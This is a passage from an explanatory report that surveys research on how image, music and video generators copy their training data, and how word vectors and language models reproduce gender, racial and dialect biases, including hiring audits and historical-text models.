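Here x is the original image, ε is the noise, and a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise. Training covers every noise level, so the network learns to clean up anything from a slightly grainy photograph to pure static.

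To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. It has the network estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats this perhaps 50 times. The early steps set the rough layout and the later ones fill in details. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives captions during training, so that the user's prompt can later steer the picture towards the requested subject.

A network that did this task perfectly would only ever return training images. The best possible guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training images, where the weight of image xᵢ is proportional to:

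exp(−‖x′ − √a · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a))

Suppose the training data has just two images, a black pixel (0) and a white pixel (1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.6. Leaving out the factor √a, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the white image gets a weight of 60%, so the best guess is a light grey. When the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the white image's weight rises to 99.995%. As the program removes the noise, the weighted average approaches a single training image.

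*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) argues that any originality in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to reach its training objective. The same is true when a language model continues a passage that occurs only once in its training data.

### Why copying starts late in training

Real networks usually don't come close to the perfect solution. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied when networks start to approach it. They trained models on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

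The quality of the pictures stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many images there were. For a network of fixed size, copying began at a point that depended on the number of images:

steps before copying starts ≈ 300 × number of training images

With 1,000 training images, the model has a window of about 200,000 training steps in which it produces good images without copying. With 4,000 images, the window grows to about 1.1 million steps. Below roughly 330 images, copying starts before image quality peaks.

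The perfect solution is jagged because, at low noise, a tiny change in the noisy picture can switch the best guess from one training image to another. Neural networks learn smooth patterns first, and the smooth part of the solution is close to what a model would learn from an unlimited supply of faces. The jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more training images.

Bonnaire and colleagues also checked whether models with small training sets copied sooner only because they had trained on each image more often. They used every image in every training step, so at any given step all the models had trained on each image the same number of times. Copying still started later in models with larger training sets.

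The figure of 300 steps per image won't apply to commercial generators, because the pictures were 32 pixels wide, the networks had at most 16 million weights, and a more common training procedure reached both points much sooner in tests on synthetic data. The design of the network also affects copying. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes several models trained on the same 1,000 faces. When each pixel's prediction could use too large an area of the picture, the model produced exact copies, while other designs produced new faces or blurs.

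### Pixel distance and learned similarity

The simplest test for a copied image compares pixels:

distance = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are matching brightness values in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait described earlier is 0.031 from the original. Nasr and colleagues counted a Stable Diffusion image as a copy if its distance from the original was at most 0.15.

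A fixed distance limit can fail badly on simple pictures. In a test with tiny photographs, a limit of 0.05 flagged almost only blue skies and green landscapes. Nasr and colleagues therefore compared each generated picture's distance from its nearest training image with its distances from the 50 nearest. One picture was 0.06 from its nearest match but was not a copy, because many other training images were about as close. Another was a copy at 0.07, because nearly all the other training images were more than 0.2 away. Like the controls in a text test, this comparison shows how close a match to expect without copying.

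Pixel distance also misses copies that the model has shifted, cropped or recoloured. Learned similarity scores can catch these. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar two lists are. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) tested ten such networks, including SSCD, trained to recognise altered copies of a picture, and CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions.

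A tool that is good at recognising the same subject can be poor at recognising the same image. CLIP scored 40 out of 100 at finding other photographs of the same Oxford building, while SSCD scored 30. But when a program kept a fifth of a photograph and generated the rest, SSCD scored 96 at finding the original and CLIP scored 9.

Copying of style needs a different test. A picture can have van Gogh's brushwork without reproducing any particular van Gogh, so a researcher would have to compare it with the artist's whole body of work. Somepalli and colleagues left style out of their definition of copying, partly because they considered it too subjective. But when they asked Stable Diffusion for named paintings by about 20 artists, the images often matched the style of the painting even when they didn't reproduce its content.

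Image generators can also reproduce recognisable people and characters in pictures that tests for copied images miss. Stable Diffusion drew an unmistakable Barack Obama, but the pixel test found no copy because even the nearest training photographs were more than 0.3 away. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reports that two generic keywords can be enough to produce a copyrighted character that the prompt doesn't name. A test for copied images would miss such a picture if the pose and background were new.

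### Counts from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The best-known counts come from models released in 2022. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues searched for copies where they were most likely to occur. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the image as a suspected copy and compared it with the training data. They also inspected the top 1,000 candidates by eye.

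Somepalli and colleagues used 9,000 random captions from the training data. A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), used 100,000 prompts that real users wrote. Both studies counted SSCD scores above 0.5.

| Model | Prompts | Pictures generated | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 captions of duplicated images | 175 million | 94 training images by pixel distance, 109 by eye |
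| Google's Imagen | 1,000 captions of duplicated images | 500,000 | 23 training images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 random captions | 9,000 | about 170 pictures (1.88%) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 user prompts | 100,000 | about 1,200 pictures (1.2%) |

The first two rows count distinct training images, and the last two count generated pictures. Dividing 94 by 175 million would understate how often the model copied, because the test flagged only pictures that came up at least ten times. The 94 images amount to about one for every 3,700 captions.

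Imagen's rate of 2.3% is about 85 times Stable Diffusion's, but the two rates aren't fairly comparable because Imagen was tested on only its 1,000 most-duplicated captions. Unusual images provide better evidence that Imagen copied more. It reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which occurred only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual.

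Of these figures, the 1.2% is the closest to a rate for ordinary use. It is far above the rate of one in 833,000 for news articles in ChatGPT conversations, but the two are hard to compare. An SSCD score above 0.5 can mean that only an object or a background matches, and some matches were false positives caused by plain textures. But the search covered only about 40% of the training images, so it must have missed some copies. The earlier search, which produced the 1.88%, covered less than 0.6%.

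### Duplicates and captions

Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. They searched only among duplicated images, so this alone doesn't show that duplication causes copying. In the first Somepalli study, which sampled captions at random, the training images that most closely matched the model's outputs appeared 34 times on average, compared with 12 for a typical image.

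This fits Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that repetition did not explain when copying occurred. If every image in a collection occurs 1,000 times, each still makes up the same share of the training data. An image gets a larger share when it occurs more often than the others.

Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers removed duplicates from its training data. The model almost stopped copying the most-duplicated images that the follow-up study checked, but users' prompts still produced other copies. Somepalli and colleagues traced part of the problem to captions. The model copied more when they repeated an image with the same caption each time, and much less when they gave each repeat a different caption. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory.

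Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a particular sofa about 20% of the time. Online shops paste many different artworks into the same photograph of a room, so the same sofa appears in many training images. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, uses "template verbatims" to mean copies that match a training image except for a part that varies. Webster extracted training images from several systems, including Midjourney v4, and found that newer systems produced template verbatims even when developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

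Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered stock photographs and brand watermarks from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions. (Watermarks also featured in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the model's developer.) Two of the recovered scenes were furnished rooms that Somepalli and colleagues had already traced to duplicated training images. Tests that rely on captions can therefore miss images contained in the model's weights.

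Some newer image generators predict a picture piece by piece, much as language models predict text. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports extracting 698 training images from one of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a test of whether an image was in the training data recognised 94.57% of these models' training images, compared with 6.38% for diffusion models. This suggests that these models retain more about individual images, although it does not mean that users could extract 94.57% of them.

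### When no single image made the difference

The counts so far are based on resemblance. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT instead asked whether a generated picture would have changed if the model had never trained on a particular image. In August 2026 they reported in *Nature Communications* that, with large training sets, the picture would often have been the same whichever single image had been left out.

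Retraining a model once for each image left out would take far too much computation. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an early version of their work, Dai and Gifford (2024) describe a method that needs less. They train a group of diffusion models, each on about half of the data, and average their noise predictions to make a picture. To remove an artist's influence, they switch off every model that trained on the artist's work and make the picture again from the same starting noise.

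Four models are enough for six artists if each artist's work trains a different pair, because four models form six pairs. If artist A's work went to models 1 and 2, switching those off leaves no running model that trained on it. Every other artist's work went to a different pair, so at least one model that trained on it is still running. With 22 models and each artist's work in 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations.

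Dai and Gifford repeat this for every artist or image and record the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. If the radius is close to zero, no single source was needed to make the picture. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the 2026 study used 24 groups of models, with training sets ranging from 256 to more than 160,000 images. The average radius shrank steadily as the training sets grew. Averaging several models might itself weaken the influence of any one image, so the researchers also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale and found the same decline.

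The share of pictures that count as unattributable depends on how large a change one ignores. In the 2024 version, a model that drew handwritten digits in pure black and white produced 3,731 pictures, of which 14 stayed exactly the same whichever source was removed. The claim for colour pictures is that the changes become too small to notice. The conclusion for collections of 100 million images is an extrapolation.

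These results are compatible with the extraction studies. Dai and Gifford remove one source at a time. If 100 websites, each counted as a separate source, carry the same photograph, removing one leaves 99 copies. The model could still reproduce the photograph, and the method would attribute the result to none of the websites. Similarly, a model could presumably still draw Mario if any one of its thousands of pictures of him were removed. The radius also describes typical pictures, whereas extraction studies look for rare ones. A generator may therefore copy a small part of its output even if most of it depends on no single image.

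The work does show that resemblance can be misleading evidence of copying. With 8,192 training digits, some generated digits had a close match in the training data, yet removing that match made no visible difference. James Grimmelmann, the law professor whose definitions appear earlier, told MIT that attribution will probably fail for "interesting models" and that courts will need other ways to assess copying. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) cites the article in the litigation against OpenAI. That case concerns language models, and nobody yet knows whether the finding applies to them.

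### Melodies and recordings

A song has a melody, lyrics and a recording, and a model can copy one without the others. For example, if a new voice sings a known tune, the melody is copied even though the audio is different throughout. Users often supply the lyrics, so words repeated from the prompt are not evidence of memorisation, though a matching melody may be.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure copying at all. Those who do have mostly found little:

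- *Stable Audio*: *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes a search that found 5,566 repeated recordings in the training data. The developers used the matching prompts, listened to the 50 outputs closest to the training data and heard no copies.
- *Stable Audio Open*: *Stable Audio Open* (2024) reports the same result from a similar test that added 11,000 random prompts.
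- *YuE*: *YuE* (2025) compares 1,200 training samples with 1,200 generated ones, using software that recognises melodies. The developers found short repeated patterns, mainly percussion loops, but no extensive copying.

The two Stable Audio results are weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests, because people listened only to outputs that software had selected by comparing general descriptions of the sound. If the software missed a copied melody, nobody would have heard it. The tutorial cites research in which memorisation was detected more reliably by comparing spectrograms, which chart the strength of each pitch over time. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) reports that the developers of another model, MusicGen, found exact and partial copies.

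Tests that deliberately target famous songs give much higher figures. In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) got the commercial generator Suno to produce a version of PSY's "Gentleman" that scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity to the original in melody and 0.97 in rhythm. They also found close matches to known songs in YuE's output. These matches need not contradict the result from YuE's developers. The developers examined the closest 1% of matches, but their 1,200 training samples may have included few or none of the famous songs that Roh and colleagues chose.

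Neither kind of test shows how often ordinary users receive a copied tune. The evidence that certain lists of tags reproduce an artist's style is even weaker. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes it as anecdotal and adds that researchers do not yet know how song generators come to replicate songs.

### Copied frames and copied movement

A generated video can copy a picture, a movement or both. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) found video models assembling scenes from memorised foregrounds and backgrounds. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then introduced separate tests for copied content and copied motion.

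The content test compares every generated frame with every frame of a training video and keeps the highest SSCD score, so one copied frame is enough to produce a high score. The motion test records the direction and speed of movement at each pixel, regardless of what things look like, and checks for three consecutive steps that match a training video. It leaves out still shots and simple camera pans, which match by chance.

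People labelled 1,000 generated videos as copies or not, and the researchers scored both tests against these labels. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed copies and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The content test scored 0.92, compared with 0.81 for an older method that compared whole videos. The motion test scored 0.87, but only 0.63 when it included still shots and pans.

Chen and colleagues extracted training videos from every open text-to-video model they tested. They chose 500 prompts likely to trigger copying, so the result does not estimate how often the models copy in response to ordinary prompts. Some of the models also reproduced still images from the training data of the image generators they were built on.

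Many people now make videos by giving a model a picture to animate. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes copying in video, including videos made this way, as relatively underexplored. If a user uploads a film still, the resulting video may show the film's characters and costumes even if the model has memorised neither. A count of copied characters in published videos would mix these cases with memorised ones unless the researcher knew what each user had uploaded.

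## Do a model's associations match the historical record?

Researchers measure how strongly a model associates one idea with another, such as nursing with women, and compare the result with psychological surveys, census data or the training text. They do this because a prejudice, unlike a copied article, has no single original to compare with the model's output. They developed the method on word vectors, a simpler technology than today's chatbots.

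### Words as vectors

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents how people use a word. The psychology paper *Speciesism in everyday language* describes one way to produce these numbers. A program deletes "knife" from "please put the knife on the table" and has a neural network predict the missing word from its neighbours. The program then adjusts the numbers to make "knife" more probable there. "Spoon" can fill many of the same gaps, so "knife" and "spoon" end up with similar numbers.

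The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have a length of 5:

cosine similarity = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Real vectors often have about 300 numbers. A similarity of 0.3 means little by itself, so tests compare one similarity with another.

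### The association test

In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists time people as they sort words. People are much faster when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the test to word vectors by replacing speed with similarity. Each word w gets a score based on two sets of attribute words, A and B:

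score(w) = mean similarity of w to A − mean similarity of w to B

The effect size then compares two groups of words, X and Y:

effect size = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of all the scores in X and Y

Here is an invented example with two flowers and two insects:

| Word | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
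| rose | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The flowers have a mean score of 0.20 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.18, so the effect size is about 1.7. The maximum effect size is 2, which occurs when all the flowers have one score and all the insects have another.

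Dividing every score in the table by ten would not change the effect size. A large effect size therefore means the two groups overlap very little, even if the differences in similarity are tiny.

To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers regroup the words and count how often the gap is larger than the real one. The example has only six possible groupings, too few to rule out chance convincingly. The original test used 25 flowers and 25 insects, which allow about 126 trillion groupings.

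### Human biases in web text

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, dropping some names that were too rare in the corpus. They found every bias they looked for, including these:

| First group | Second group | First group is closer to | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
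| Flowers | Insects | pleasant words | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | pleasant words | 1.53 |
| European American names | African American names | pleasant words | 1.41 |
| Male names | Female names | career words, not family words | 1.81 |
| Maths words | Arts words | male words | 1.06 |
| Science words | Arts words | male words | 1.24 |

They also tested names from a hiring experiment in which economists answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. The European American names were also closer to pleasant words in the vectors, with an effect size of 1.50.

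Effect sizes from tests on word vectors can't be compared with those from tests on people. The vector test has no human subjects, so its standard deviation describes variation among words rather than people. The link between women and family had an effect size of 0.72 in people and 1.81 in the vectors, but this doesn't mean the vectors are more than twice as biased.

*Science* published the paper in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropping "necessarily" from the title.

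### A century of jobs and adjectives

The same team compared the vectors' gender associations for 50 occupations with American employment statistics for 2015. They used a slightly different score, which divides each word's result by the spread of its own similarities. The more strongly the vectors associated an occupation with women, the more women worked in it, with a correlation of 0.90. For names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the association with women had a correlation of 0.84 with data from the 1990 census. Vectors from another algorithm, trained on news articles, ranked the occupations similarly.

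Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, found a weaker relationship. In their vectors from Google News, women's share of each job explained 49.9% of the variation in how strongly the jobs were associated with women, compared with 81% for the other study's correlation of 0.90. The two studies used different vectors, occupations and formulas, so the gap has no single explanation.

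Garg and colleagues then examined separate sets of vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The associations followed employment in every decade, but women's share explained as little as 12.3% of the variation. The average across all occupations matched the census much better. It moved steadily towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered these jobs. The method is therefore better at tracking broad changes than at estimating, for example, how many women were chemists in 1930.

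In 1910 the adjectives most associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and by 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". "Hysterical" was in the top five in 1920 but outside the top 100 by 1990. The largest shift between neighbouring decades came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. The adjectives associated with Asian surnames changed from "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" to "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive".

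There is little historical evidence to check such lists against. Psychologists asked Princeton students in 1933, 1951 and 1969 which traits they attributed to Chinese people. The students' answers explained 14.6% of the variation in the vectors. Changes in their answers between 1933 and 1969 explained 47.2% of the changes in the vectors, though for only a small set of adjectives. Garg and colleagues could not study Black Americans this way because their method identified ethnic groups by surname, and many Black and white Americans share surnames.

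### What the correlations prove

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they match. If a model halved women's share of every job, its correlation with the census would still be 1. Garg and colleagues found a similar, consistent error. In every decade, the words for jobs with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men than to the words for women.

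Although the vectors closely match the census, there is strong evidence that they capture stereotypes as well as employment statistics. Garg and colleagues compared the vectors with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job seemed. These ratings explained 65.5% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 45.2% for the census figures on the same jobs. When a job seemed more feminine to the raters than the number of women in it would predict, the vectors usually erred in the same direction, and the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.811.

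A word-association test can't distinguish accurate reporting from prejudice. In word vectors trained on the *New York Times*, words for terrorism were closer to words for Islam than to words for Christianity throughout 1988 to 2005. The association grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after September 11, 2001. Accurate coverage of those attacks would have strengthened it even if no journalist had written a prejudiced sentence.

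Comparing countries adds further complications. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* covers 82 languages on Wikipedia and 75 in a larger web collection, and reports stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The languages of richer countries also tend to have more text online, which makes their vectors more precise. Such a study has to rule out that the stereotypes are only easier to detect in those languages.

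Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest that people, too, might acquire prejudices just by learning a language. Their results fit that idea, but the researchers did not test it. People who already hold a prejudice would also write text that contains it.

### Older men and younger women

Gender stereotypes about age are easier to check than most, because a person's age is a fact. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women looked younger than men on every platform. American census data, however, shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

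Some of the researchers' image collections record celebrities' true ages, so make-up and photo filters can't explain the whole age gap between women and men. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb. Those pictures may accurately reflect an industry that favours young actresses, but pictures of ordinary occupations are harder to explain this way. Google Images showed men as older than women in service and production jobs, although the women in those jobs were older in every census year the researchers examined.

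Language models contain the same association. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how strongly OpenAI's GPT-2 Large linked each of 3,495 social roles, from "intern" to "chairman of the board", with men and with old age. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models showed a similar pattern. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is evidence about what models learn from web text, not about current products.

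In June 2024, researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. Within the same occupation, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. When the model graded the résumés, it gave higher marks to older applicants, and age helped men more than women. But among the youngest applicants, women scored higher than men. An association inside a model can thus affect what it writes and how it judges people, but the size of the effect has to be measured separately.

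Such pictures can also influence people. In one experiment, 459 Americans searched Google for a picture of someone in a given occupation and then estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who had chosen a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had chosen one of a man.

### Models trained only on old text

Historical language models learn only from text written before a chosen date. Asking a modern model to imitate the past is a poor substitute. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of period prose, but its output did not match the period's style. Output from a fine-tuned model passed an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose.

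Models trained on old text can reproduce its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the developers gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory statistics. Given the prompt "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice instead. These single samples show that a prompt can bring out the prejudice, but they don't measure how often it appears unprompted.

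Developers of other historical models give similar warnings. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) says that a model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) cautions that its model of pre-1931 English text reflects the values of that text and can be offensive.

*TimeCapsule* (2026) comes closer to a measurement by mapping 50 terms from nineteenth-century writing about civilisation and empire. In its Victorian model, "progress" was close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern model arranged the terms very differently. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the researchers chose words related to empire, and reducing many dimensions to a two-dimensional map can distort distances.

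Keeping modern knowledge out of a historical model is difficult. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Its developers also used a modern AI model, Claude, to judge its answers during post-training, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid such influence by taking every answer in their post-training data from old documents. They checked their model, TypewriterLM, by measuring the probability it assigned to descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, whereas a modern model showed little difference.

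Even a perfect cutoff would not make such a model representative of its time. Digitised books from Harvard's library make up 97.68% of TypewriterLM's corpus. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, are one of the corpus's few records of ordinary people's speech and make up 0.07%. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an article in the newsletter Res Obscura, reports that talkie adopts personas such as a physician, a journalist and a gentleman, often in London. These personas resemble the people who published books. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating a historical model as a person sampled from the population of the time, because the poor and marginalised left fewer texts.

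This matters because people may use the models as historical evidence. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent past viewpoints, was built partly because models might mislead users who ask "what Victorians thought about" some social problem. At best, the answer reflects what published Victorian writers said about it.

### The corpus, the past and the present

As with the pictures of chief executives, how we judge an association depends on what we compare it with. A historian studying Victorian prejudice wants a model that matches the corpus. But the corpus may misrepresent the world as it was, so a historian studying Victorian workers wants a model that matches that world instead. A recruiter needs at least a model that does not misrepresent today's workforce.

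The census comparison by Guilbeault and colleagues includes a case in which matching the training data conflicts with matching the census. In the category the census calls resources, Google Images showed men as older than women. An image generator that was trained on those pictures and reproduced the age gap exactly would be accurate to its corpus. But in two of the census years, women in these jobs were older than men, so the generator would have the difference backwards. For the other years it would have the direction right but exaggerate the gap, because the gap in Google Images was larger than in any census year.

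A claim that a model "reflects reality" therefore needs to specify a year as well as a source. The year makes no difference for service and production jobs, where women were older than men in every year. For those jobs, the same generator would match its corpus but always misrepresent the workforce.

### Changing the training data

The best way to find out whether text causes a bias is to change the text, retrain the model and measure the difference. Comparing word vectors from different decades comes close to this experiment, but topics, authors and word meanings also change between decades.

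Levine and colleagues built a cleaner comparison by training a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on recent web text. They compared the two models' language skills, numeracy and knowledge, but not their prejudices. An association test on both models would show how much the choice of corpus affects their associations, but not which texts were responsible.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) traces bias to particular documents. Some word vectors are calculated from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together. Deleting a document subtracts its pairs from the table, so the researchers could estimate how each deletion would change the result of an association test. They then deleted selected documents and trained new vectors. The bias changed by about as much as they had predicted, which is direct evidence that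 those documents contributed to it.

Researchers have done a similar experiment with full language models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites 2023 work on the Pythia models as an example of how developers could rebalance the data when a bias emerges. In that work, the researchers repeated the last part of training after changing masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models favoured gender stereotypes less than the originals. Since only the pronouns differed, the change in the text must have caused the change in the models. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because text used late in training influences a model more than text used earlier.

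## How prejudiced are current models, and does post-training remove it?

Association tests show which ideas a model links together, but an employer or a bank needs tests of the model's output to know whether those links affect what it writes and decides. In the most recent hiring audit, leading models treated applicants with typically Black and typically white names almost equally. Researchers have found larger biases when the cue is a dialect or a neighbourhood, though mostly in older or smaller models. Post-training appears to have removed some biases, reversed some and hidden others.

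### Paired tests, open-ended tests and benchmarks

A **paired test** gives a model two versions of one case that differ only in a name, a dialect or a group label. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed GPT-3.5 Turbo 24,024 pairs of job applications, one application at a time, and asked whether to give each applicant a phone interview. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with a typically white name, and in 443 only the applicant with a typically Black name. In the other pairs both applicants got the same answer, so the gap in interview rates is:

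(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This design isolates the effect of the name, but a model unaffected by names may still be affected by dialect or a photograph. Names also suggest social class, so a gap between two names may not be entirely due to race.

In an **open-ended test**, researchers prompt a model for many stories or images and count who appears in them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes an audit of 51,300 pictures from 27 image generators. Some prompts specified a person's ethnicity or nationality, sex and occupation, and others left one of these out to see what the generator drew by default. Counts can miss how a picture portrays someone. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared standard bias scores for five image generators with people's ratings, and the two agreed only partly.

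A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. CrowS-Pairs, for example, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one about another group. The Bias Benchmark for QA contains questions that a short text leaves unanswered, such as which of two people committed a theft. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model can learn to handle this format without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

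Small changes in wording can alter the results of any of these tests, so careful researchers use several phrasings.

### Dialect and hidden stereotypes

The best-known evidence of hidden bias is a paired test in which nobody mentions race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives that might come next. A word's association with the dialect depends on the ratio:

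probability after African American English / probability after Standard American English

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the tweet and 0.1% after its translation, the ratio is 2.

The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", but when the models had only the dialect to go on, they were all negative, such as "lazy". The dialect associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in the surveys of Princeton students, which began in 1933.

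Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These trials are unrealistic, so the direction of the gaps is more informative than their size.

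The translations might have differed from the tweets in polish as well as dialect, but unpaired tweets by different people gave similar results. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general dislike of non-standard English could not explain the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues studied post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives openly linked to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the adjectives linked to African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. They conclude that this training hid the prejudice without removing it. They suggest this happened because developers know about open racism and filter it out, while feedback data contains no examples that teach a model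 to treat African American English and standard American English equally.

### Word lists and forced choices

GPT-4 does very well on standard bias benchmarks. On the Bias Benchmark for QA, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. But *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it produced stereotypes when a task didn't look like a question about prejudice.

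They adapted the Implicit Association Test by giving a model a shuffled list of words and asking it to write one of two group names next to each. The scoring formula comes from an earlier version of the paper, Bai, Wang and colleagues' *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024):

bias = share of group A's words that fit its stereotype + share of group B's words that fit its stereotype − 1

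In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science or maths. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another response, it matched all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant words with "white", which gives the maximum score of 1.

In another test, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia.

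Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 21 stereotypes, using more than 33,000 prompts. They found bias on 19 of the stereotypes in the word test and on 19 in the decision test. From their statistics, the average bias works out to 0.42 standard deviations for words and about half that, 0.22, for decisions. The decision test shows which way a model leans when it has almost no information except gender or race, whereas a real employer would also supply qualifications.

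### Hiring, lending and medicine

Audits with realistic applications give a different picture of race and hiring. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on applications for real job advertisements. They modelled the design on a field experiment at 108 large American companies, where applicants with white names had a 1.6-point advantage. In this selection of their results, a positive gap favours white names:

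| Model | Gap in interview rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (could be chance) |
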